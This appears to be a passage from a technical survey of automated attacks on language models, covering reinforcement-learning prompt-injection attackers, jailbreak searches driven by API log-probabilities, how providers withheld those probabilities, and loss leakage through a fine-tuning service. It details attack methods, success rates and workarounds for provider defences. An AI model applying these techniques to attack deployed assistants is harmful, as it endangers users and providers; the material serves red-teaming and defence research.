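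The identity follows from writing the expectation as a sum over triggers, differentiating each term, and replacing $\nabla \pi$ with the equivalent $\pi \nabla \log \pi$. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through these steps for attacks on text classifiers and chat models. The paper's reward is the drop in a model's confidence in the correct answer, which requires gray-box access, but the identity also holds for a reward of 0 or 1.

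The term $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x)$ is the direction to adjust the attacker model's parameters so that it writes $x$ more often. The reward $r(x)$ multiplies this term, so a trigger with zero reward contributes nothing. The expectation is over triggers that the attacker model writes, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling triggers, testing them and averaging the results. Black-box access is enough because the target model affects only $r(x)$.

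With a reward of 0 or 1, failed triggers add nothing to the estimated gradient, so the attacker model in effect trains only on its successes. If no trigger in the sample succeeds, the estimate is zero.

### Groups with identical scores

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the estimate less noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method for language models, uses the group average for this purpose. The attacker model writes $K$ triggers for the same task, and the training program compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

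$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $A_i$, called the advantage, replaces the reward in the policy gradient. A positive advantage makes the attacker model more likely to write that trigger again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If one trigger in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The attacker has then used 16 queries and learned nothing about which triggers are better.

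When each trigger succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ succeed is $p^K$ and the chance that all fail is $(1-p)^K$. The probability of a group with identical scores is therefore

$$P(\text{identical scores}) = p^K + (1-p)^K$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success probability of one trigger | Groups with identical scores | Average number of triggers tested per informative group |
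|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 108 |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 16 |

Larger groups hardly help when successes are rare. At $p = 0.001$, a group of 32 is about twice as likely as a group of 16 to contain a success, but it requires twice as many queries. The attacker therefore needs roughly $1/p$ queries to get an informative group, whatever the group size. Groups also become uninformative as $p$ approaches 1, but this matters little because the attack then succeeds almost every time.

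### When successes are rare

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, studied what goes wrong when an attacker model trains with ordinary GRPO against a well-defended target. The attacker model finds a few successful triggers and starts to imitate them. Its output becomes repetitive, and it stops exploring before it finds an approach that works widely. The researchers also argue that the many failures in each update outweigh the few successes, which are more informative because they reveal a weakness rather than only ruling out one wording.

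The PISmith method keeps the reward at 0 or 1 and changes other parts of the training. While successes are scarce, it gives the attacker model a bonus for varied output, capped to keep the text coherent. It also gives extra weight to successful triggers. Both adjustments shrink as the success rate rises.

The main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. The 4-billion-parameter attacker model trained on 100 question-answering examples and then attacked 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new to it. Its triggers succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for ordinary GRPO, 11% for TAP, and 48% for RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer is an earlier reinforcement learning attack that deals with rare successes by training against an undefended model alongside the real target.

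Removing the bonus for variety cut PISmith's success rate to 9%, and removing the extra weight on successes cut it to 57%. The second result is a little surprising because GRPO already gives a lone success as much weight as all the failures in its group combined, but giving successes even more weight evidently still helped.

The 87% comes from a fairly forgiving test. The attacks typically tried to make the model insert an advertisement or report a fake outage, and another language model counted any reply that followed the main intent as a success. Yin and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated assistants use tools for email, banking and travel. A program checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's action with the right details. On AgentDojo, PISmith's triggers succeeded 24% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, and 52% after training on more varied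 tasks.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) also identifies all-failure groups as the main obstacle, but its method, AutoInject, changes the reward. A separate language model compares each new trigger with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. AutoInject adds this probability to the reward, so two failed triggers can get different scores. (Other attacks use the target model itself for such comparisons.) Because the probability comes from the separate model, the attacker still needs only black-box access to the target.

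AutoInject learns a short suffix to add to a human-written instruction. On AgentDojo, it succeeded on 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded on 11.5%, compared with 1.6% for the best template. Chen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 32 of the hardest cases, where AutoInject succeeded on seven and the best template on one.

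To find out how much the comparisons contributed, they removed parts of the method and repeated the attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Version of AutoInject | Success on GPT-4.1-nano | Success on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Success and failure alone were almost enough on the easier target. On GPT-5-nano, the comparisons added 11.6 percentage points to the success rate when the attacker was trained, but only 2 points when the attacker model stayed fixed. The comparisons therefore helped mostly by providing a training signal, as expected from the identical-score calculation.

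In another test, Chen and colleagues measured how much learning adds over random variation. They replaced the trained attacker with a program that randomly changed part of the best suffix so far, using the same score and query limit. The program succeeded on 34.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.8% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 58.0% and 11.5% for AutoInject.

### When there are no successes at all

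PISmith can make better use of rare successes, but it needs some to start with. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) reports that PISmith had a 0% success rate against both Luna and Terra, two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. RL-Hammer also scored 0%. Chenlong Yin is the first author of both PISmith and this paper, so a poor implementation of PISmith is unlikely to explain its result.

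When every trigger fails, every advantage is zero, so giving the advantages a larger weight has no effect. The bonus for variety can still change the attacker model, but the model has no successes to learn from. GPT-5.6 was an especially hard target because OpenAI had trained it to withstand attacks from the company's own attacker model, GPT-Red.

Yin and colleagues solved the problem with a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly robust target models. The attacker model trains against an easier target, then carries on from there against a harder one. The tasks and the 0-or-1 reward stay the same. The results come from AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo:

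| Targets used in training, in order | Tested on | Success with one trigger | At least one success in ten triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Training first against an easier target is not enough, as the GPT-4o-mini row shows. The attacker model did well against GPT-4o-mini by bluntly cancelling the user's request, a tactic that newer models have learned to reject. Training against GPT-5-nano taught it to present the attacker's task as part of the user's, an approach that also worked on stronger models.

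Before each stage, Yin and colleagues check whether the attacker model already sometimes succeeds against the next target. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. By the usual 95% bound, its success probability could still have been as high as 0.17%, but even then about 97% of groups of 16 attempts would have had identical scores.

The attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts against Terra, which was enough to start from. The successes were spread unevenly across tasks. If every task had the same 1.9% chance, about 17% of tasks would have had at least one success in ten attempts, but only 6.1% did (11 of 180). The probability of an informative group therefore has to be calculated for each task and then averaged, as Yin and colleagues do. Putting the average success rate into the formula would make the training signal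 look much more common than it was.

The trained attacker also worked, without further training, on models it had never encountered. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 47.3% of cases against OpenAI's newer GPT-6-Luna and 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The untrained attacker model never succeeded against either. An attacker can therefore learn on a cheaper or more permissive model and then attack one that it could not have learned on directly, because every early attempt would have failed.

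GPT-Red's targets also change during training, because Wallace and colleagues train it together with a varied group of defending models that get stronger as it does. This may help keep successes from disappearing, although the main purpose is to produce harder training examples for the defenders. GPT-Red is not purely black-box, since it often sees the log-probabilities of the target's tokens.

### Success rates and query costs

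The headline results of the three studies are hard to compare:

| Method | Target and test | Success rate | Best competing result in the same test | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | Meta-SecAlign-8B, 13 sets of tasks | 87% | 48% (RL-Hammer) | 32,000 in total |
| AutoInject | GPT-5-nano, AgentDojo | 11.5% | 4.8% (random changes, same score) | Up to 260 per case |
| PISmith with curriculum | GPT-5.6 Terra, AgentDyn | 18.3% | 0% (PISmith alone, RL-Hammer) | No total reported |

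AutoInject's 11.5% is the lowest of the three results, but its targets and tests were different from those of the other two. It also had up to 260 queries to optimise a suffix for each case it attacked. The other two figures are success rates for single triggers that an already trained attacker wrote for cases mostly outside its training data.

The only target and benchmark that PISmith and AutoInject share is GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo. PISmith's success rate was 24%, about twice AutoInject's 11.5%, even though PISmith learned only from success and failure. This doesn't show that a 0-1 reward is better, because PISmith's attacker model was also more than twice as large, wrote the whole trigger rather than just a suffix, and had trained on some of AgentDojo's tasks. AutoInject's results with and without comparisons are better evidence of whether a denser reward helps, because everything else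 stayed the same.

The number of queries needed also depends on how many cases the attacker has. PISmith used 15,000 queries for training and 17,000 to test ten triggers on each of 1,700 cases. TAP needs no training, but it starts afresh on each case and used about 48 queries per case, or 82,110 in total. At these rates, PISmith needs fewer total queries than TAP once there are more than around 390 cases. An attacker with a single target conversation would use far fewer queries with TAP, although TAP succeeded much less often on this model.

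At 260 queries per case, AutoInject could need up to about 247,000 queries for all 949 AgentDojo cases, though it stops early when it finds a suffix that works without disrupting the user's task. Some suffixes can be reused, but they work much less often. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of a recurring family of nonsense suffixes worked on 70 of the 949 cases (7%), compared with 58% when AutoInject optimised a suffix for each case.

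Yin and colleagues do not report the total cost of their curriculum, but they could not afford to train against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded against Sol in at least one of ten attempts on 7.3% of cases. This attack is weak, but it meets their own criterion for starting another stage of training.

### Denser rewards and their errors

A reward that includes comparisons or grades is a proxy for the 0-1 loss, even if the final test counts only successes and failures. PISmith and the curriculum method keep a 0-1 reward but do not exactly follow the gradient of average success. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a large group multiplies the contribution of a task with success rate $p$ by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A task with a 1% success rate then gets a weight of about 10, compared with 1 for average success and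 100 for cross-entropy. GRPO therefore gives more weight to difficult tasks than the 0-1 loss would, as long as those tasks produce any successes.

A comparison model gives a denser reward, but it can be consistently wrong, for example by preferring triggers that sound authoritative when the target has learned to resist them. More samples bring a measured success rate closer to the true rate, but more queries do not correct the comparison model's bias, and training teaches the attacker model to exploit it.

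AutoInject limits the damage by giving the comparisons less weight as the search goes on. At the start, though, they count for slightly more than success, so a failed trigger that does very well in the comparisons can score higher than a successful one that does badly. The reward also includes whether the assistant completed the user's task, when the attacker can observe this. This favours attacks that the user is less likely to notice, but it also departs from the 0-1 loss and requires information that an outside attacker often lacks.

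An attacker that learns from grades can also drift towards an easier goal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses a judge model that grades jailbreak attempts on several scales from 0 to 10. Adding the grades together could give a decent score to a fluent prompt on a harmless subject, so the method multiplies the other grades by the grade for faithfulness to the original goal. A prompt that abandons the goal then scores almost zero.

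An attacker model can exploit even a 0-1 reward if the judge accepts invalid attacks, such as those that alter a part of the conversation no real attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues use programs and language models to detect such attempts, and give them a reward of 0 whether or not they work on the target model.

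## Cross-entropy computed from log-probabilities that an API returns

An attacker who can read token probabilities can measure how close the target model is to writing the target string, even before any attempt succeeds. The attacker gets these probabilities from the API, the interface through which a company sells access to its model, but most APIs return less information than the calculation requires.

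### Scoring a string that the model did not write

The log-probability of a target string is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each token's log-probability is conditioned on the target tokens before it, even if the model would have generated different ones.

An API that scores text supplied by the user can return every term of the cross-entropy in one call, but most APIs report probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates. If the model starts its reply with a different word from the target, such as "I", the API reports probabilities for the words that could follow "I", but the attacker needs them for the words that follow the first target token. The attacker therefore has to score the target one token at a time, so a target of 18 tokens takes at least 18 calls for every candidate trigger.

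APIs also tend to return only a short list of likely tokens. If the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, which add up to 0.99, a target token missing from the list has a probability of at most 0.01. The attacker cannot tell whether it is 0.009 or one in a billion. The loss is therefore flat while the target is very unlikely, which is when a graded score would help the attacker most. An API that reports only the chosen token is even less useful, because the attacker learns a target token's probability only after the model has picked it.

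### Local proposals and remote scores

Two groups worked around these limits in 2024, both with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as a target. They ran a small open model locally to propose candidate triggers and chose among them using the remote model's log-probabilities.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo write 574 harmful strings word for word. Their program made 8,192 variants of the best trigger so far, each with one random token changed, and scored them on Mistral 7B, the local model. It then sent the best 32 to GPT-3.5 and used its loss to choose which ones to keep. Mistral 7B had no safety training, so triggers optimised on it alone would have been of little use against GPT-3.5, but it was good enough to filter out poor candidates.

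The attack produced 79.6% of the target strings for up to 10 cents each, and 86.0% for up to 20 cents. Part of this success came from a well-chosen starting text, which elicited 28% of the strings before any search. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings. The attack worked better on short targets, with a success rate of 97.9% for those no longer than the 20-token trigger.

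The API returned slightly different log-probabilities each time. Hayase and colleagues scored one trigger 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in the total. The best and worst candidates the search kept usually differed by at least 3, so a single reading was enough to rank most of them.

The researchers used open models to measure the gain over transfer (optimising a trigger on one model and using it unchanged on another). Triggers optimised only on Vicuna 13B never produced the target string on the smaller Vicuna 7B. When Vicuna 13B proposed the candidates and Vicuna 7B scored them, the success rate was 38.8%. It rose to 79.1% when Vicuna 7B did both, which amounts to white-box access. These searches used nearly 400 times as many queries as the attack on GPT-3.5 allowed.

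The gain is probably smaller for ordinary jailbreaks. Making a model produce an exact string is a hard test for transfer, because a trigger may make another model more compliant in general without making it use particular words. Hayase and colleagues cite earlier jailbreaks that transferred to GPT-4 46% of the time but to Claude only 2%.

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) attacked the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose API returned the five most likely tokens. At each step, they used gradients from a local model, Vicuna 7B, to generate 128 candidates. They kept the 32 that did best on Vicuna and scored those with the target model.

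Each target token could take two calls to score, and the average target had about 18 tokens, so 32 candidates needed about 1,150 calls. A budget of 25,000 calls would have lasted only 21 steps. The researchers saved calls by dropping a candidate as soon as the target model's most likely token differed from the target, if another candidate had matched more of the target. This can discard the candidate with the lowest total loss, but it allowed many more steps.

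They tested PAL on 50 harmful requests and read the replies to decide which were really harmful. Llama-2-7B is an open model, but they treated it as if it were behind the same API:

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (outputs only) | 4% | 80% | 58% |
| Random search with log-probabilities | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| PAL | 48% | 78% | 70% |
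| PAL, with the local model fine-tuned during the attack | 42% | 84% | 74% |

Sitawarin and colleagues took the first two TAP figures from the paper that introduced TAP, which used a slightly different criterion for success. They did not test transfer by itself. The comparison with random search gives an idea of what the local model added on Llama-2-7B, where the success rate rose from 26% with random search to 48% with PAL. PAL also started from a better trigger, which had already been optimised on the local model.

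The number of queries is a misleading measure of cost here. On the November version of GPT-3.5, PAL with fine-tuning needed an average of 6,100 queries per successful attack, compared with 29 for TAP. But PAL cost an estimated $0.88 per success and TAP $1.68, because PAL's queries were short and requested only one token each, while TAP also used GPT-4 to grade the replies.

Only six of PAL's 37 successes on that model contained the exact target string. In most of the others, the model used a slightly different opening or went straight to the harmful content. The log-probability of the target string was useful in the search but would have been a poor estimate of the final success rate.

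### The hinge loss

PAL does not use cross-entropy to rank triggers. It uses a hinge loss, which Carlini and Wagner had earlier used to attack image classifiers. For the target token $y^{*}_t$, this is the gap between the likeliest wrong token and the right one, or zero if the right one is ahead:

$$L_{\text{hinge}}(t) = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{j \neq y^{*}_t} \ell_j - \ell_{y^{*}_t}\Big)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the logit of token $j$. Subtracting the same number from every logit gives the log-probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' values is the same in both. An attacker can therefore compute this loss from log-probabilities alone.

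Cross-entropy keeps falling as a token's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even if the model would have chosen that token anyway. The hinge loss is already zero at 0.6, so a search can lower it further only by improving tokens that are still behind. Consider two triggers and a target string of five tokens:

| | Blocked start | Narrow leads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first target token | 0.02 | 0.40 |
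| Probability of its strongest rival | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Probability of each later target token | 0.99 | 0.40 (strongest rival 0.30) |
| Cross-entropy, summed | 3.95 | 4.58 |
| Hinge loss, summed | 3.81 | 0 |
| Writes the target if the model always takes the likeliest token | Never | Always |
| Writes the target if the model samples | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Cross-entropy favours the trigger with the blocked start, while the hinge loss favours the other. The hinge loss suited PAL's tests because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. If the model samples from its full distribution instead, the summed cross-entropy correctly ranks the triggers by how likely they are to produce this exact string.

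There is little evidence for the hinge loss by itself. Sitawarin and colleagues report that it worked better than cross-entropy, and included it in an improved version of GCG, the white-box attack. That version produced the target string on Llama-2-7B for 80% of requests, up from 56%. However, slightly changing the target so that the reply could begin with a space, as this model's replies normally do, was enough to reach 76%. The improved attack also gained 10 percentage points on each of two other models, but other changes to the search contributed to those gains.

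To compute the hinge loss, the attacker needs the log-probabilities of the target token and the most likely other token. A list of the top five tokens is enough if it includes the target. Otherwise, the attacker knows only that the gap is at least as large as the gap between the first and fifth tokens. If the API returns only the chosen token, greedy decoding shows whether the loss is zero, but not how far the target is behind the top token. On GPT-3.5, PAL also required the target to have a log-probability lead of 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the second token, because a target with a very small lead might lose it on the next call. To check this lead, the attacker has to see the second most likely token as well as the first.

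### When forced tokens score well but the model does not write them

The trigger with the blocked start shows how a target can have a fairly low loss without the model ever producing it under greedy decoding. Four of the five tokens are almost certain, but only once the attacker has supplied the first one. Machine learning researchers call this way of scoring teacher forcing. (Averaging the score over the tokens, as in Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, makes such a blockage harder to see.)

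Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, introduce an attack called RAILS with a loss that takes account of this. It compares the target with the text that the model writes by itself, $\hat y$, under greedy decoding. With $c$ as the model's input, including the trigger, the loss for the target token at position $k$ is

$$L_{\text{AR}}(k) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \hat y_i \neq y^{*}_i \text{ for some } i < k \\ -\log p\big(y^{*}_k \mid c,\, y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_{k-1}\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

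They call this the autoregressive loss and set the penalty $C$ to 100. Every token after the first mistake adds 100 to the loss, however likely it would be after the right beginning. In the example above, the blocked start has a total loss of about 404 and the narrow leads 4.58, so the ranking reverses. The search prioritizes extending the part of the target that the model already writes, and uses probabilities to choose between triggers that get equally far. PAL dropped candidates by a similar rule, mainly to save queries.

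RAILS combines this loss, weighted at 90%, with the ordinary teacher-forced loss, weighted at 10%. It makes random token changes, scores about a thousand candidate triggers at each step, and records them all. After the search, it picks 50 candidates with low loss and 50 from different stages of the search, runs them on the model, and has a judge evaluate the full replies. Up to 20 of the triggers that pass go into the final test.

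On open models, RAILS reached final success rates of 90.2% for Llama 2, 92.7% for Llama 3, and 100% for Vicuna, Qwen and Baichuan2. GCG's published success rate on Llama 2 is 43.9%. A request counts as a success for RAILS if any of the final triggers works, so part of the difference comes from having more attempts.

A separate comparison on Llama 2 gave RAILS and GCG the same number of evaluations and the same trigger length:

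| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete RAILS | 80% |
| RAILS with a single final trigger | 78% |
| RAILS without the autoregressive loss | 77% |
| Basic random search | 42% |
| GCG | 45% |

The autoregressive loss made little difference here. Most of the improvement came from using a judge to choose among many recorded candidates, and hardly any came from multiple final attempts. In effect, RAILS uses log-probabilities for a long search that takes little computation per candidate, then uses a small number of 0-1 results to find the triggers that lead to more than an agreeable opening. Basic random search did about as well as GCG without using gradients, which suggests that gradients also added little on this task.

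In these experiments, Nurlanov and colleagues ran the models themselves and could read the logits of every token. They could also have computed gradients but chose not to. They never read log-probabilities from a closed model. To attack GPT and Gemini, they optimised triggers on groups of open models and sent the finished triggers to the closed ones. Such groups are easier to assemble for an attack without gradients, because it can handle models that split text into tokens differently.

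The transferred triggers succeeded on 82.9% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% against GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 figure comes from a different group of open models, chosen after the fact. Triggers from the group used for the other two figures succeeded on 12.2% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 requests, so the difference between 12.2% and 22.0% is four requests. All three targets are now old, and the results show how well triggers transferred between models of that period, not what an attacker could do with the closed models' own probabilities.

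### From one target to the probability of success

RAILS uses the judge only at the end of the search. The identity that Xu and colleagues derive shows how an attacker could include the probability of success in the loss, by raising the likelihood of several targets, each weighted by $\pi$, the distribution of the model's own outputs restricted to successes. In the email attack, suppose the probabilities are 0.02 for the bare function call, 0.03 for the call after a greeting and 0.05 for the call after a summary. If these are the only successes, $\pi$ gives them weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. An attack with the bare call as its only target puts all the weight on the least likely success.

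Xu and colleagues' identity concerns gradients, while an attacker who works through an API replaces whole tokens. A related inequality covers changes of any size. Let $p$ be the output probabilities with the current trigger and $p'$ those with a new one. With a 0-or-1 judge,

$$\log \frac{P'(\text{success})}{P(\text{success})} = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

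The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If the new trigger raises the average log-probability of the targets, weighted by $\pi$, by $d$, it multiplies the probability of success by at least $e^d$. Raising the log-probability of a single target string does not guarantee this. Suppose the new trigger changes the three probabilities to 0.04, 0.03 and 0.06. The weighted average log-probability rises by 0.23, so the probability of success must rise by at least 26%. It actually rises by 30%, from 10% to 13%.

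Two difficulties are the shortage of successful outputs early in a search and the number of API calls required. If the API scores one token at a time, three targets take about three times as many calls as one.

Xu and colleagues' own attack, OPUR, needs white-box access because it uses gradients to change the trigger. It inserts the target action into several of the model's sampled replies and optimises against all of them together. Like RAILS, it ranks candidates by how many target tokens the model gets right before its first mistake. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, OPUR succeeded 75.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 37.5% for GCG and 61.9% for the best competing method. The rate fell to 56.8% with one sampled reply per step instead of three, which supports using several targets. OPUR had only a small advantage on InjecAgent, a test of indirect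 prompt injection, where it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 47% for the best alternative.

### Hidden probabilities and how providers closed them off

The 2024 attacks needed the probabilities of tokens outside the top five that the API returned. Some APIs let users make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to keep a word out of a reply. An attacker could use this feature to raise a token's score until it appeared in the returned list. Because the attacker knew how much the score had changed, they could work out the token's original probability.

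OpenAI restricted access to log-probabilities in stages, according to Hayase and colleagues. Around September 2023, it stopped returning log-probabilities for text in the prompt, which users had relied on to score a whole target string at once. In March 2024, it changed the API so that adjusting a token's score no longer affected the list of likely tokens. A slower way to recover the log-probabilities still worked in May 2024, but it made the attack considerably more expensive.

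Other companies' APIs already returned less. Sitawarin and colleagues listed nine APIs in early 2024. Five returned some log-probabilities, only two covered the full vocabulary, and Anthropic's returned none.

Besides enabling attacks with triggers, probabilities can reveal prompts that the user was not supposed to see, so providers have another reason to withhold the probabilities. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly from the open model Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. They needed the probabilities of only a few thousand tokens at each step, because the full list is largely redundant.

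Hiding probabilities also harms ordinary developers, who use them to see how confident a model is in an answer. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that hiding them would not stop attacks such as TAP, which need only the model's replies.

### What the major services return in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Google mostly do not return log-probabilities. In the November 2026 version of its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which is the text it generates to work through a problem before it answers. Users cannot switch off reasoning in two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

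| Company | Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Gemini 3.x | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Yes, but only past users have access to the models |

Where OpenAI offers log-probabilities, its API reference describes them as an addition to the model's own messages, so they cover text the model generated, not a target string the user supplies. In spring 2026, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several GPT-5 models. They could usually get the probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more of the most likely tokens often caused an error. One user later got a longer list of tokens from GPT-5.4.

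Google withdrew log-probabilities within about a year of offering them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini would return them on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the limit at 20 likely tokens for each output step. By April 2026, users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that their requests for log-probabilities had stopped working.

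The clearest explanation is a reply to J_Kvt's question in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The reply confirmed that the 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intentional. It dates from August 2026 or earlier, so it does not settle whether Gemini 4 returns them. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one user in the April thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. Google limited the 2.5 models in September to people who had already used them, according to Tech Dev Notes' documentation log.

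Under these policies, an attacker cannot directly repeat the 2024 attacks against the strongest models in the table. The smaller GPT-6 models still return some probabilities, but only with reasoning switched off. Most assistants that act on a user's behalf probably run with reasoning on, and a model may detect a hidden instruction while it reasons. A trigger optimised with reasoning off would therefore also have to work with reasoning on, and the attacker could not tell from the loss during the search whether it does.

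## A fine-tuning service whose reported loss stands in for cross-entropy

A provider that hides log-probabilities in its ordinary API may still reveal something close to them through a fine-tuning service. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own pairs of inputs and desired answers. Customers never receive the weights, but the service reports the loss during training so that they can see whether the training is working. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used this loss to optimise prompt injections against Google's Gemini models.

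### How a training loss reveals a probability

At each training step, the service measures how likely the model is to give the desired answer, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy of the desired answer, which is also what a gray-box attacker wants to minimise. Customers normally want every step to change the model, so the losses reported later in a job come from a changed model. Labunets and colleagues set up training so that each step barely changed the model, and every reported loss therefore measured how likely the nearly unchanged model was to give the desired answer.

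To score a trigger, the attacker submits a training example whose input is a prompt containing the trigger and whose desired answer is the target string. A low loss means that the trigger makes the target string likely. The attacker needs only the losses, not the fine-tuned model, and can use them to guide a search in the same way as exact log-probabilities from an API.

Unlike most APIs, the service has to score whatever answer the customer supplies, even one the model would almost never write. It scores the whole string at once, and a single job can score many candidate triggers. But Google did not document how the service calculated the loss, so the researchers had to find out whether the reported loss was close enough to cross-entropy to be useful.

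### The fitted relation

Google's business platform, Vertex AI, reported the average log-probability of Gemini's replies. Labunets and colleagues assumed that Vertex AI and the fine-tuning service ran the same model, and used these averages as the true values. For three prompts, they cut Gemini's reply off at different lengths and compared the training loss with the total negative log-probability. Both grew in proportion to the length of the reply. The difference between them stayed nearly constant for each prompt but varied between prompts.

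They concluded that the reported loss is the sum of two terms. If $c$ is the whole input, including the trigger, and $y^{*}$ is the target string, then

$$L_{\text{reported}}(c, y^{*}) = K(c) - \log p(y^{*} \mid c)$$

The first term, $K(c)$, depends only on the input. The second term is the cross-entropy of the target string, summed over its tokens. Summing avoids the problem in Google DeepMind's tests, where averaging hid a single unlikely token.

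One of the paper's examples suggests that $K$ can be large. Gemini was prompted to repeat a three-word phrase. The reported loss was 16.1 when the desired answer was the correct phrase and 41.7 when the first word was changed. A model that can follow simple instructions should give the correct phrase a probability close to 1, so most of the 16.1 probably came from $K$.

Nobody outside Google knows how the service calculates $K$. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the loss may cover the input as well as the answer, and perhaps hidden tokens that the service adds. If so, $K$ would be higher for inputs that the model finds improbable, and the loss would be biased against the random-token triggers that this attack uses.

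### Why the input term matters

If $K$ were the same for every candidate, it would cancel out when the attacker compared two losses. But the trigger is part of the input, so changing the trigger can change $K$. Take two triggers with the same target string:

| | Input term $K$ | Cross-entropy of the target | Reported loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0.25% |
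| Trigger B | 13 | 4 | 17 | 1.8% |

Trigger B makes the target about seven times as likely, but trigger A has the lower reported loss, so the search would keep A. Repeating the measurement would not help, because the error comes from the inputs, not from random sampling.

The problem is worse for short answers. Suppose that the cross-entropy per token varies between candidates with a standard deviation of $s$, that $K$ varies independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma_K$, and that the answer has $l$ tokens. The share of the variation in reported loss that comes from the cross-entropy is

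$$R^2 = \frac{l^2 s^2}{l^2 s^2 + \sigma_K^2}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma_K = 1$, this share is 4% for an answer of two tokens, 50% for ten tokens and 99% for a hundred. A longer answer increases the differences in total cross-entropy but not the differences in $K$.

This calculation assumes that the average cross-entropy per token varies as much for long answers as for short ones, which may not be true in an attack. If triggers differ only in how likely they make the first token, as with the function call discussed earlier, a longer answer does not make the loss more reliable.

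### Tests of the proxy

To test the relation, Labunets and colleagues collected Gemini's answers to ten open-ended questions and cut them all to the same length. They measured the correlation between the training losses and the log-probabilities, then repeated this for different lengths. The correlation was weaker for short answers and almost perfect for long ones, as expected from the formula.

The ten questions had unrelated inputs and answers, while an attacker compares slightly different triggers with the same target string. Both $K$ and the cross-entropy are likely to vary less across those triggers, and a high correlation across unrelated questions doesn't show which of them varies more there.

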